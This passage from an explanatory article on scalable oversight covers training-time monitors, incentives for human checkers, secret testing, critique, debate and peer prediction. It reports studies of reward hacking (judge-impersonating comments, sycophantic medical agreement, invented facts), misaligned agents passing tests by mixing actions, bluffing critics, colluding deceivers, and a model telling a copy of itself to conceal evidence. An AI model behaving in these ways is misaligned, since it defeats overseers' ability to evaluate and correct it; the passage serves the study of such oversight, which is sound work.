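Wong and colleagues then made the monitors more sensitive and the problems easier. They also used a stronger judge or, when the monitor was a probe, dropped flagged outputs. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, these changes together lowered the rate of such agreement by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the improved judge stopped the model from padding them with invented facts, but the improved probe had little effect.

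No method eliminated cheating in every task without some loss of performance. The researchers also knew what the loopholes were, and used only one small model, which didn't reason in writing. The probe results differ from those of Jiang and colleagues, whose classifier remained accurate when they penalised a coding agent for triggering it. Developers therefore can't assume that a monitor will stay accurate when it is used in training, and have to keep testing it against ground truth.

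### Paying the people who check

Nobody observes the developer's auditing either, and her incentive to do it carefully weakens as the agent improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human–AI contracting paradox. If an AI system hardly ever fails, a checker spends nearly all her effort on work that was already right. Her employer may then prefer to accept occasional failures, or even to use a less reliable system that keeps her alert.

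Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, work out what vigilance costs. Suppose the AI system makes a mistake with probability m. A checker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, catches a mistake with probability e, and bears a cost of e²/2. If she earns R for every correct final answer, her effort affects her pay only when the AI system is wrong, so her best choice is

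e = mR.

Her employer has to pay 5 per correct answer to get an effort of one half if the system is wrong 10% of the time, 50 if it is wrong 1% of the time and 500 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. She would receive nearly all of that money even if she checked nothing. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of her answers can avoid this problem, even if it uses random spot checks or compares her with other checkers. The necessary payment may grow more slowly under the best rule, but it still has no upper limit as mistakes become rarer.

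Their solution is for the employer to plant mistakes, replacing the AI system's answer with a wrong one in a share s of cases and paying a bonus b for each planted mistake that the checker corrects. The checker's best effort is then e = sb, however reliable the system is. If 5% of cases contain a planted mistake and the bonus is 10, her effort is one half and the average bonus is only 0.25 per case. When the aim is to collect data, the employer also has to decide which cases are worth labelling. Yin and colleagues optimise both decisions within one budget. In their experiments, this produced more accurate estimates for the same money than either planting mistakes or choosing cases well alone.

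Planted mistakes make a checker more attentive, but they don't give her knowledge she lacks. If the forum developer's employer plants only familiar bugs, she will look harder for those.

They also have to resemble real ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden test questions for people who compare pairs of AI answers should have a clear answer and look like all the others. To find such questions, they picked the comparisons about which a reward model was most confident. In an experiment with 90 annotators, getting these questions right was a better sign of careful work elsewhere than following obvious instructions such as "Please select the first option".

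Annotators who know that a bonus depends on passing a test can also do just enough to pass. Adding test questions therefore helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. In the model by Liu, Wang and colleagues, checking four times as many answers reduces the employer's loss from imperfect monitoring by a little over half if the bonus is all or nothing, and by three quarters if the bonus rises steadily with measured quality.

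### Hiding which cases count

Audits fail for the same reason if the agent can tell when one is coming. If the developer runs her long test only on Fridays, she has no chance of catching a leak in a patch submitted on any other day, and even an enormous penalty will improve only Friday's patches. She has to choose which patches to audit after the agent has submitted them, in a way it can't predict.

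*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) examines an agent that wants to pass its tests so that it can misbehave once deployed. If the agent knows when it is being tested, it behaves well until deployment and the tests don't catch it. But a developer can run many copies of the agent, or reset its memory after each test, so that it can't tell a test from the real task. It then has to behave well with the same probability in both.

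Suppose a misaligned agent gains 1 from the bad action once deployed, loses 1 from the good action and gets 0 if the developer never deploys it. She deploys it only if it chooses the good action in every test. Always choosing the good action would get it deployed but leave it with a loss, while always choosing the bad one would mean that it never got deployed. Its best policy is to mix the two:

| Number of tests | How often it chooses the good action | Chance of deployment |
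| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% |

An aligned agent passes every test, so with enough tests the developer can screen out misaligned agents almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues show that she can do this even without committing to a policy in advance.

If the agent has more to gain from deployment, the developer may do better by deploying it anyway and relying on its uncertainty to deter it from bad actions. An agent that gains 4 from the bad action would accept deployment even if it had to choose the good action up to 80% of the time. If the developer gains 1 from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one, she gains 0.6 on average at that rate. To get the most from this approach, she has to commit in advance.

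The agent may pick up clues about whether a task is real or a test. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reasoned about its evaluation environment during METR's tests. Chen and colleagues find that a developer who commits to a policy can still screen almost perfectly if the clues are imperfect and she runs enough tests. She could also leave the agent's memory intact and vary the number of tests at random, but this works only if the agent believes she will sometimes deploy it without testing.

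In the model, the developer is assumed to recognise the bad action in a test, but the forum developer would approve the quick patch there just as she does in ordinary work. She therefore needs test cases whose hidden faults she already knows about, such as old bugs that caused leaks, and the agent must not recognise these cases from its training data.

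## Helping the overseer with critics and debate

The developer can only audit for leaks she has thought of, but a second AI system, acting as a critic, could point her to others. Suppose the critic reads the forum agent's quick patch and the surrounding files, then reports how to break the patch: start a private thread, delete the author's account, and export the thread as a stranger. The developer tries this in two minutes and sees the leak. She doesn't have to trust the critic, because she has checked its claim herself.

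Suppose she gives zero to any patch with a confirmed leak, and the critic finds a share c of real leaks. The agent, which puts the chance of a leak at 70% for the quick patch and 5% for the thorough one, then expects these rewards:

quick patch: 0.95 × (1 − 0.70c)

thorough patch: 0.85 × (1 − 0.05c)

The thorough patch gets more reward once c exceeds about 0.16. The critic can therefore miss five leaks in six and still change which patch training favours, as long as it examines every patch and the agent can't predict which leaks it will miss.

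### Who earns what

The critic needs a reward for finding faults in the agent's work. In the simplest scheme, called critique, the judge reads the critic's report before scoring the work. The critic earns a reward when the judge checks a reported fault and agrees that it is real.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who picks a winner. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to reveal what the other left out. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

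In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and others proposed in 2018, developers first train assistants by rewarding them for doing well on tasks that people can judge, such as summarising a file or searching for a counterexample. People then use the assistants to evaluate harder work, and these evaluations become the reward for the next agent. An error in an early assistant can carry over into everything it helps to evaluate.

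Prover–verifier games are meant to train models to produce work that a weak checker can follow. In the version Kirchner and others published in 2024, one prover earns a reward for correct solutions that a small verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones using known answers, so the method needs ground truth from the start.

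All of these schemes use a judge, but peer scoring can work without one. It rewards systems for how well their answers predict one another.

Early experiments tested only whether AI help makes people better at hard questions. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues, proposed studying tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current AI systems can't. In its trial, people chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering questions from exams and about long passages. They did substantially better than either they or the assistant did alone. The trial didn't reward the assistant for exposing errors, so it provides little evidence about what an agent would do under such a reward.

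### Five pairings of debater and judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. A proposer answers a problem and argues for its answer. A critic, played by the same model, agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argues alone.

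The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, whereas in many earlier experiments the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read. Debate helped in those experiments, but it helped less when the judge could read the text too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters quoting it. A critic that just quoted the second file would help the forum developer. The network owner already sees all the traffic but can't interpret it, and needs a critic that makes this evidence easier to judge.

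Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance by macro-F1. The F1 score for a class of answers is

2h/(2h + a + m),

where h is the number of answers the judge correctly puts in the class, a is the number it wrongly adds and m is the number it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time, but its two F1 scores are 0.82 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge that approves 66 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 0.79.

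The code problems came from programming contests and the logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a coloured grid.

| Proposer and critic, then judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Correct verdicts that the judge had verified, without → with a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
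| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

The gain in the top row was 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat this as the safer estimate.

In the three pairings that improved, most of the gain came from judges recognizing more wrong answers. In training, each endorsement of a wrong answer would have rewarded a mistake, and these endorsements fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all answers. The drop is larger as a share of wrong answers alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were wrong 37.5% of the time, and its judge went from endorsing about half of those wrong answers to endorsing 22%.

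One contest problem asked for a tree with n nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The proposed program rejected sums below n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one easy case, then approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, built a test with three nodes, and saw that the program returned a tree with the wrong sum.

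### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in all three successful pairings and in neither of the others. The critic has to classify answers better than the judge does when the judge sees only the answer, and the judge has to verify the critic's claims. Models checked answers better than they produced them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

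The gpt-oss judge often summarised the critic's report instead of checking it. In one case, a short program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output was 1. The critic identified this input, though it misstated what the program printed. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the study can't show how much each one matters. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule. An AI reviewer estimated the verification rates from samples of transcripts, and no person checked its judgments, although the fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be sampling error.

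In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge also takes on many of the critic's misses. As a critic, Opus 4.6 endorsed about half of the wrong answers it had proposed itself. The study didn't test critics from other model families.

Debate helped a stronger judge less. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B cut the gain from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the judge scored higher without a critic and about the same with one. Adding a second proposer instead of a critic didn't reliably help the judge, so the benefit doesn't come simply from giving it more to read.

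Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, the verdict after a full debate matched the verdict after the critic's opening statement 94% to 99% of the time. For the Gemini pairing, a full debate cost about $0.49 per puzzle, compared with about $0.13 for a single critique.

A program can check the answers to these tasks, so the results may not extend to research plans or essays. Debate can fail even in mathematics. In one pilot debate on an olympiad problem, the critic confirmed the proposer's arithmetic without questioning its reading of the problem, and both endorsed a wrong answer.

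People seem to use debates differently from models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments in which 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants in each experiment started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. When one copy argued alone, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining the judges' votes, with some weighted more than others, gave a larger gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

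Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help. When copies of one model discussed a case, copies in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

### A weaker model as the critic

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study were stronger than the judge. But the only model an overseer trusts may be weaker than the agent. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) use such a model to criticise the agent's answers without grading them. The weak model suggests what to reconsider, such as a missing condition or an untested boundary case, and the agent revises its answer. This differs from weak-to-strong generalization, in which the weak model supplies the labels.

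Working alone, Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and Qwen3-8B solved 72%. The larger model solved 75% after the smaller one criticised its answers. In another test, criticism from a small Phi-4 model raised a larger one's success at following precise instructions from 62% to 72%.

Some of that improvement may have come from the larger model's chance to revise, rather than from the critic's advice. Jin and colleagues also tested deliberately bad advice. Where they could find one, they reused a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. With 16 attempts at each instruction task, the agent succeeded at least once on 78% of tasks without critiques, 88% with the bad critiques and 91% with ordinary ones. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were 84%, 83% and 90%, so the content of the critique seems to have mattered more there.

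Jin and colleagues then trained the agent to give, without a critique, the answer it would have given with a useful one. Its score on the instruction tasks rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. On science questions, its score rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

The weak model received no reward for its critiques and played no part in selecting them. The researchers kept a critique only if it seemed relevant and the revised answer was correct, a filter that requires known answers or another reliable check. They also didn't compare the method with training on the weak model's own labels. The study shows that weak models can give useful hints, but an overseer without ground truth would still need a way to recognise them.

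### As the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another should win ten games out of eleven. Models played four games in which an overseer tried to stop or expose an opponent, and they fitted a curve for how skill in each role depends on general ability.

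| Game | Overseer's estimated success against a system 400 points more capable |
| --- | --- |
| Debate, where the overseer judges two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where players look for a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code, where the overseer looks for a planted fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames, where a monitor tries to stop an AI system escaping | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge's estimated success rate in debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time. Debate's figure is much higher than those for the other games, but they aren't directly comparable because random play almost never succeeds in the other games.

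Backdoor code is the closest of these games to the forum patch, because the program has to pass its tests and still give a wrong output on some input. More capable models won more often as attackers, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder for the overseer to spot than those of less capable models.

The figures already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against an equally capable opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Against a system 400 points more capable, the overseer has an even chance of succeeding. Adding a model halfway between them in ability gives the overseer at each step a 200-point advantage and a 76% chance of success. Both steps must succeed,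 so the overall chance is 0.76², or 58%. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 56%, because there are more chances to fail. In games that favour the opponent at equal ability, intermediate steps generally don't help.

Engels and colleagues told the models to act as adversaries but didn't train them to win. They also treated the steps as independent, although a model that evaded one overseer might help the next model deceive its own.

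### Arguments that neither side can untangle

Debate can also fail between equally capable debaters. To settle a claim too large for the judge to check, the debaters can divide it into parts and examine one they dispute. The honest side then has to find a false part.

Suppose the agent claims that a huge number is prime, and divides this into 1,000 smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a different range. In fact the number is the product of two large primes, so exactly one of the smaller claims is false. The critic can quickly show with the Miller–Rabin test that the number isn't prime. But to identify the false claim it would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If it picks a claim at random, the debate continues on a true one 999 times in 1,000, and the agent appears to be right. The judge could run the same test here, but most disputes have no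 such test.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. The agent may not know which of its claims is false either, so penalising it for hiding what it knows wouldn't help.

Under the proposed remedy, the critic estimates the probability that each claim is true, in this case 99.9%, rather than having to find the false one. The agent then has to pick a claim and argue that the critic's estimate is too high or too low. The agent can't find the false claim either, so it can't tell which estimates are wrong (they are "computationally indistinguishable" from the truth). A 0.1% doubt about each of 1,000 claims adds up to one expected error, so the critic can accept nearly every claim and still reject the whole argument.

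The guarantee assumes that the critic has computing power comparable to the agent's and that the judge is right about the simplest claims at the end of the debate. The agent's argument also has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change its conclusion. A sound proof with 1,000 essential steps may fail this requirement, because a critic could give each step a 0.1% chance of being wrong and reject the proof. An honest agent would then need a different argument, and there may not be one. The theory also describes debaters that have found good strategies, and training may not produce such debaters.

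A critic who finds the leak in the quick patch does not need this protocol. The claim that the thorough patch is safe is more like the claim about the prime number, because that claim must hold for every path through the code.

### Training on debate

Most of these experiments used debate to judge finished answers, without rewarding anyone for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same network learned to play both agent and critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the agent's final answer was correct. The agent's reward was the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers used known answers only to measure the results.

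| Source of the agent's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. It made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the agent learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in nearly every answer. With a critic, the agent didn't learn to do this, and its accuracy stayed near the peak. A developer without known answers to show when to stop training would value that stability more than the two extra points.

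Some of the stability may come from slower learning. To keep the two roles balanced, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the agent to solve problems. Slower learning alone might have delayed the collapse, but it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

The critic also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

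A reward of 1 − r also gives the critic an incentive to attack sound work. Some versions of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did and instead quibbled over the wording of problems. In the forum case, such a critic would be rewarded for talking the developer out of the thorough patch. Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree and had not been trained to win.

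That difference may explain why rebuttals helped only when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. Against this weaker judge, the critic learned to bluff, inventing quotations and accusing the agent of misreading the problem. Letting the agent reply kept the judge more reliable and improved accuracy.

In a separate experiment, researchers rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, although it could learn to classify the same solutions accurately when it gave the verdict itself. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy.

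Other training results are mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar mathematics study by Wells and others, in which the agent became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the easier problems in that study left too little for the models to learn. Earlier work by Arnesen and others found that training models to win debates about reading passages made the judge more accurate. None of these studies shows that debate training works where nobody can check the answers. In that setting, a developer could see that her critic wins almost every debate, but she could not directly measure how often the critic should have won.

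## Scoring systems by how well their answers predict one another

Unlike critique and debate, peer prediction doesn't require a judge to decide who is right. The overseer asks several agents the same question and rewards each one according to how much its answer helps predict the others' answers. She needs neither the ground truth nor an opinion of her own. If two agents have each investigated whether a patch leaks private threads, one agent's finding helps predict the other's, while a guess would not.

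### From customer reviews to language models

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) for settings such as product ratings and academic reviewing. Suppose a rater calls a product "good". The system estimates how likely a second rater is to say the same, perhaps 70%, then applies a scoring rule to that prediction, using the second rater's report as the outcome. If the second rater is honest, the first earns the most by being honest too, because a false report leads the system to a worse prediction.

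The system can make this prediction only if it already knows how raters' opinions correlate. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removes that requirement by also asking people to forecast how others will answer. It gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose three in ten reviewers say a patch leaks, but on average they predicted that only one in ten would. "It leaks" then scores well, although most reviewers say otherwise. Rewarding simple agreement would instead teach reviewers to keep quiet about unpopular facts they had found.

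These methods suit ratings and multiple-choice answers better than free text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends peer prediction to written reviews by using a language model to estimate how likely one review is, given another.

### How a weak expert scores an answer

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train AI systems. Several agents answer a question separately. One is the source and another is the target. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source earns

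log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

The agents take turns in both roles and don't know which one they are playing. The expert never has to say which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the agents. It reads three earlier questions with both agents' answers to learn how they tend to answer. The researchers then calculate the probability the expert gives to the target's exact words on the new question.

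Suppose half of all patches leak, and two agents, the source and the target, each judge a patch correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. Before seeing the source's answer, an expert who knows these rates assigns a probability of 50% to each of the target's two possible answers. Afterwards, the expert assigns 82% to the answer that matches the source's and 18% to the other. The source's reward, in nats, is ln(0.82/0.50) = 0.49 when the two agree and ln(0.18/0.50) = −1.02 when they disagree.

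| What the source reports | Agreement with an honest target | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own finding | 82% | 0.22 |
| The result of a coin toss | 50% | −0.26 |
| The opposite of its finding | 18% | −0.75 |

If both agents called every patch "sound", an expert who had learned this would be certain of the target's answer from the start, so the source's answer would add no information and earn zero.

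### What the theorem guarantees

When the expert knows how the agents answer, the source's average reward equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. An agent that alters its finding can reduce this information but can't increase it. Qiu and colleagues use this fact to prove that honest answers are an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives an agent a higher reward. An honest answer reports what the agent concluded, which may still be wrong.

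Other equilibria can give the same reward as truthful reporting. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), which measures shared information differently, proves that a report can match the reward for truthful reporting only by relabelling the answers. If both forum agents swapped "sound" and "leaks", and the expert learned of the swap, each agent would still earn 0.22.

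The theorem assumes a shared prior, meaning that all the agents and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Models trained on different data may not. A second theorem therefore lets beliefs vary, provided that the agents and experts are independent draws from the same population. With probability 1 − δ, no agent can then gain more than ε by lying, if the number of agents and the number of experts are each at least

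16(I₀ + L₀)/ε · log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + K/δ).

K is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how strongly one agent's answer can bear on another's, and L₀ limits how far beliefs can differ. For a yes-or-no question with I₀ + L₀ = 1.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 960 agents and 960 experts. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,000 characters, it gives more than a million of each with the same limits. Smaller pools may well be enough, but only experiments can show that.

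### Results with language models

Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it, using about 37,000 questions from 85 fields. Four copies of Llama, one of them told to deceive, answered the questions, and SmolLM, a 0.135-billion-parameter model, served as the expert. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score, and it regained most of the accuracy it had lost. Training on grades from a judge worked less well, even when the judge was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used known answers only to measure accuracy.

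This was a fairly easy test. Three of the four copies answered honestly, so honest answers were in the majority from the start. The researchers also collected the pairs before training, so the damaged model couldn't keep searching for answers that would mislead the expert. Rentschler and Roberts's graders failed only after a long search of that kind.

A second set of experiments compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked best when the size gap was wide, including gaps of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms the expert's prediction more and loses more reward. The same trend held with agents from three model families, with equal numbers of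 honest and deceptive agents, and with Wen and colleagues' question-answering model, which nobody had instructed to deceive.

The advantage disappears with larger experts. The next table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for agents with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
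| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A developer who has a capable model she trusts would do better to use it as a judge.

An expert's size doesn't fully predict whether it works. As an expert, Qwen2.5-7B scored the honest version above the deceptive one on 66% to 81% of questions, depending on which of six models was answering. Qwen2.5-3B did so on only 44% when copies of Qwen2.5-7B were answering, which is worse than chance. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best, so in practice the method needs a little ground truth, although in theory it needs none.

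The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that models' starting beliefs differ less in scientific subjects, which would bring those subjects closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions.

### Agreeing about something irrelevant

The theorem treats an agent's finding as the only thing it could report. In reality, an agent notices many things about a patch. Suppose half of all patches are longer than ten lines, and length has nothing to do with leaks. If both agents answer "leaks" for long patches and "sound" for short ones, they always agree. An expert who has learned this from their earlier answers raises its estimate from 50% to 100%, so each agent earns

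ln(1/0.5) = 0.69,

more than three times the reward for honesty. An agent that went back to honest answers on its own would mislead the expert half the time and lose heavily. Keeping the expert from learning wouldn't help. An expert that still expected honest answers would pay 0.49 for every agreement, and the agents could collect that by calling every patch "sound".

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. They consider students who grade one another's essays and can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. A scheme designed without knowing how the students' observations are distributed can't distinguish which observation it is rewarding. For any such scheme, there are settings in which honest reporting is not the best equilibrium for everyone. If careful reading also takes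 effort, there are settings in which every student would be better off if they all reported a feature they can see at a glance. An essay example in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) has the same figures as the forum example, 0.6931 for a shared signal of length and 0.2218 for a noisy signal of the writing.

Much of the earlier theory excluded the problem by assumption. According to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), schemes that use many questions usually assume that agents can tell the questions apart only through the private signal the overseer wants. That assumption fails when patches differ visibly in length. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported honestly and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

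During training, a network may learn to recognise a long patch well before it can recognise a broken permission check, though not because it avoids effort as a student does.

### Shared mistakes and copies of one model

Agents can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so a less accurate source can earn more. Suppose the target is right 90% of the time. A source that is always right agrees with it 90% of the time and earns 0.37 on average from an expert who knows this. A source that makes exactly the same mistakes as the target always agrees with it and earns 0.69.

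Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared mistakes more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Using agents from several developers therefore helps less than it might seem to, and may help even less as models improve.

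In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but agreement among the models didn't show which one. Peer prediction is more refined than a vote, but it also has to infer knowledge from how answers correlate.

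Copies of one model create a further difficulty because the theorem considers one agent changing its answers at a time, while training changes all the copies that share a network at once. Suppose copies of the forum agent review the quick patch, and 70% miss the second file and answer "sound", while 30% find the leak and answer "leaks". With the rewards from the first example, "sound" averages a reward of 0.04 and "leaks" averages −0.57. Training then makes the wrong answer, "sound", more common, much as majority voting would.

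The theorem doesn't rule this out, because an agent that has read the second file knows more than the answer "leaks" conveys. It may also know that its peers usually miss that file, and so expect more reward for answering "sound". Peer prediction is therefore weakest when quality is hardest to see, because only one agent has found the relevant fact. A longer answer that named the file and explained why other reviewers would overlook it might help the expert more, but only if the expert could use the explanation.

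None of this requires the agents to plan together. If they do, the guarantee no longer applies, since Qiu and colleagues prove only that one agent can't gain by deceiving alone. In their tests with four agents and a Mistral expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest agents, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, the honest agents still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed when there were three. The deceivers had separate instructions to lie and didn't try to coordinate. More capable systems might try, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it told another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

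### Removing cheap signals and adding trusted checks

An overseer who suspects that agents are reporting length can tell the expert how long each patch is. The expert can then predict length-based answers without the source's help, so those answers earn nothing, while honest findings still earn 0.22. Lu and colleagues do this for academic reviews by giving the predicting model a synopsis of the paper, such as its abstract, so that a review that only repeats the abstract adds nothing. They also have a language model rewrite each review in a standard style, so reviewers gain less from sounding alike.

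They tested the idea on real conference reviews by replacing a person's review with one from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The replacement lowered the average score, more so for GPT-3.5, and supplying the synopsis made the drop larger for both models. Nobody in this test was trying to raise the score. The remedy also removes only the features the overseer has thought of, and copies of a model may share habits she has never noticed.

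Gao and colleagues recommend checking some reports against a trusted evaluator's. They show that a flat payment for the unchecked reports works better than peer prediction.

Suppose a trusted reviewer is right about 90% of patches. An honest report agrees with hers 82% of the time, and a report based on length agrees 50% of the time. If the overseer gives each checked report a reward of 1 for agreement and subtracts the 0.5 expected by chance, the average reward is 0.32 for an honest report and 0 for one based on length. Suppose also that the agent counts the effort of an honest review as a loss of 0.032.

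| Payment for unchecked reports | Share of reports she must check |
| --- | --- |
| The same amount whatever the agent says | 10% |
| Agreement with a peer, minus the 0.5 expected by chance | 42% |

With flat payments, honesty is worthwhile once the chance of a check times 0.32 covers the effort, whatever the other agents do. With peer prediction, agents who all report length earn 0.5 on every unchecked patch, so the overseer has to check enough patches to make honesty more attractive. Gao and colleagues prove that when agents share a signal that takes little effort to see, such as length, flat payments need no more checks than any of the peer prediction schemes they examined to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone. Peer prediction might still be useful with fewer checks if training settled on honest answers, but the overseer couldn't confirm that from the scores, because agents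 that report length earn higher ones.

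## Drawing on what the model knows through weak labels and internal states

Most of the schemes so far reward an agent for something it writes. If the forum agent's network already distinguishes patches that leak from patches that don't, the developer could try to draw out that judgement directly. She could train the network on labels she knows to be unreliable, have it find its own labels, or read its internal activity. None of these methods helps with faults the network can't detect, and coding agents often can't distinguish their working patches from their broken ones.

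### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

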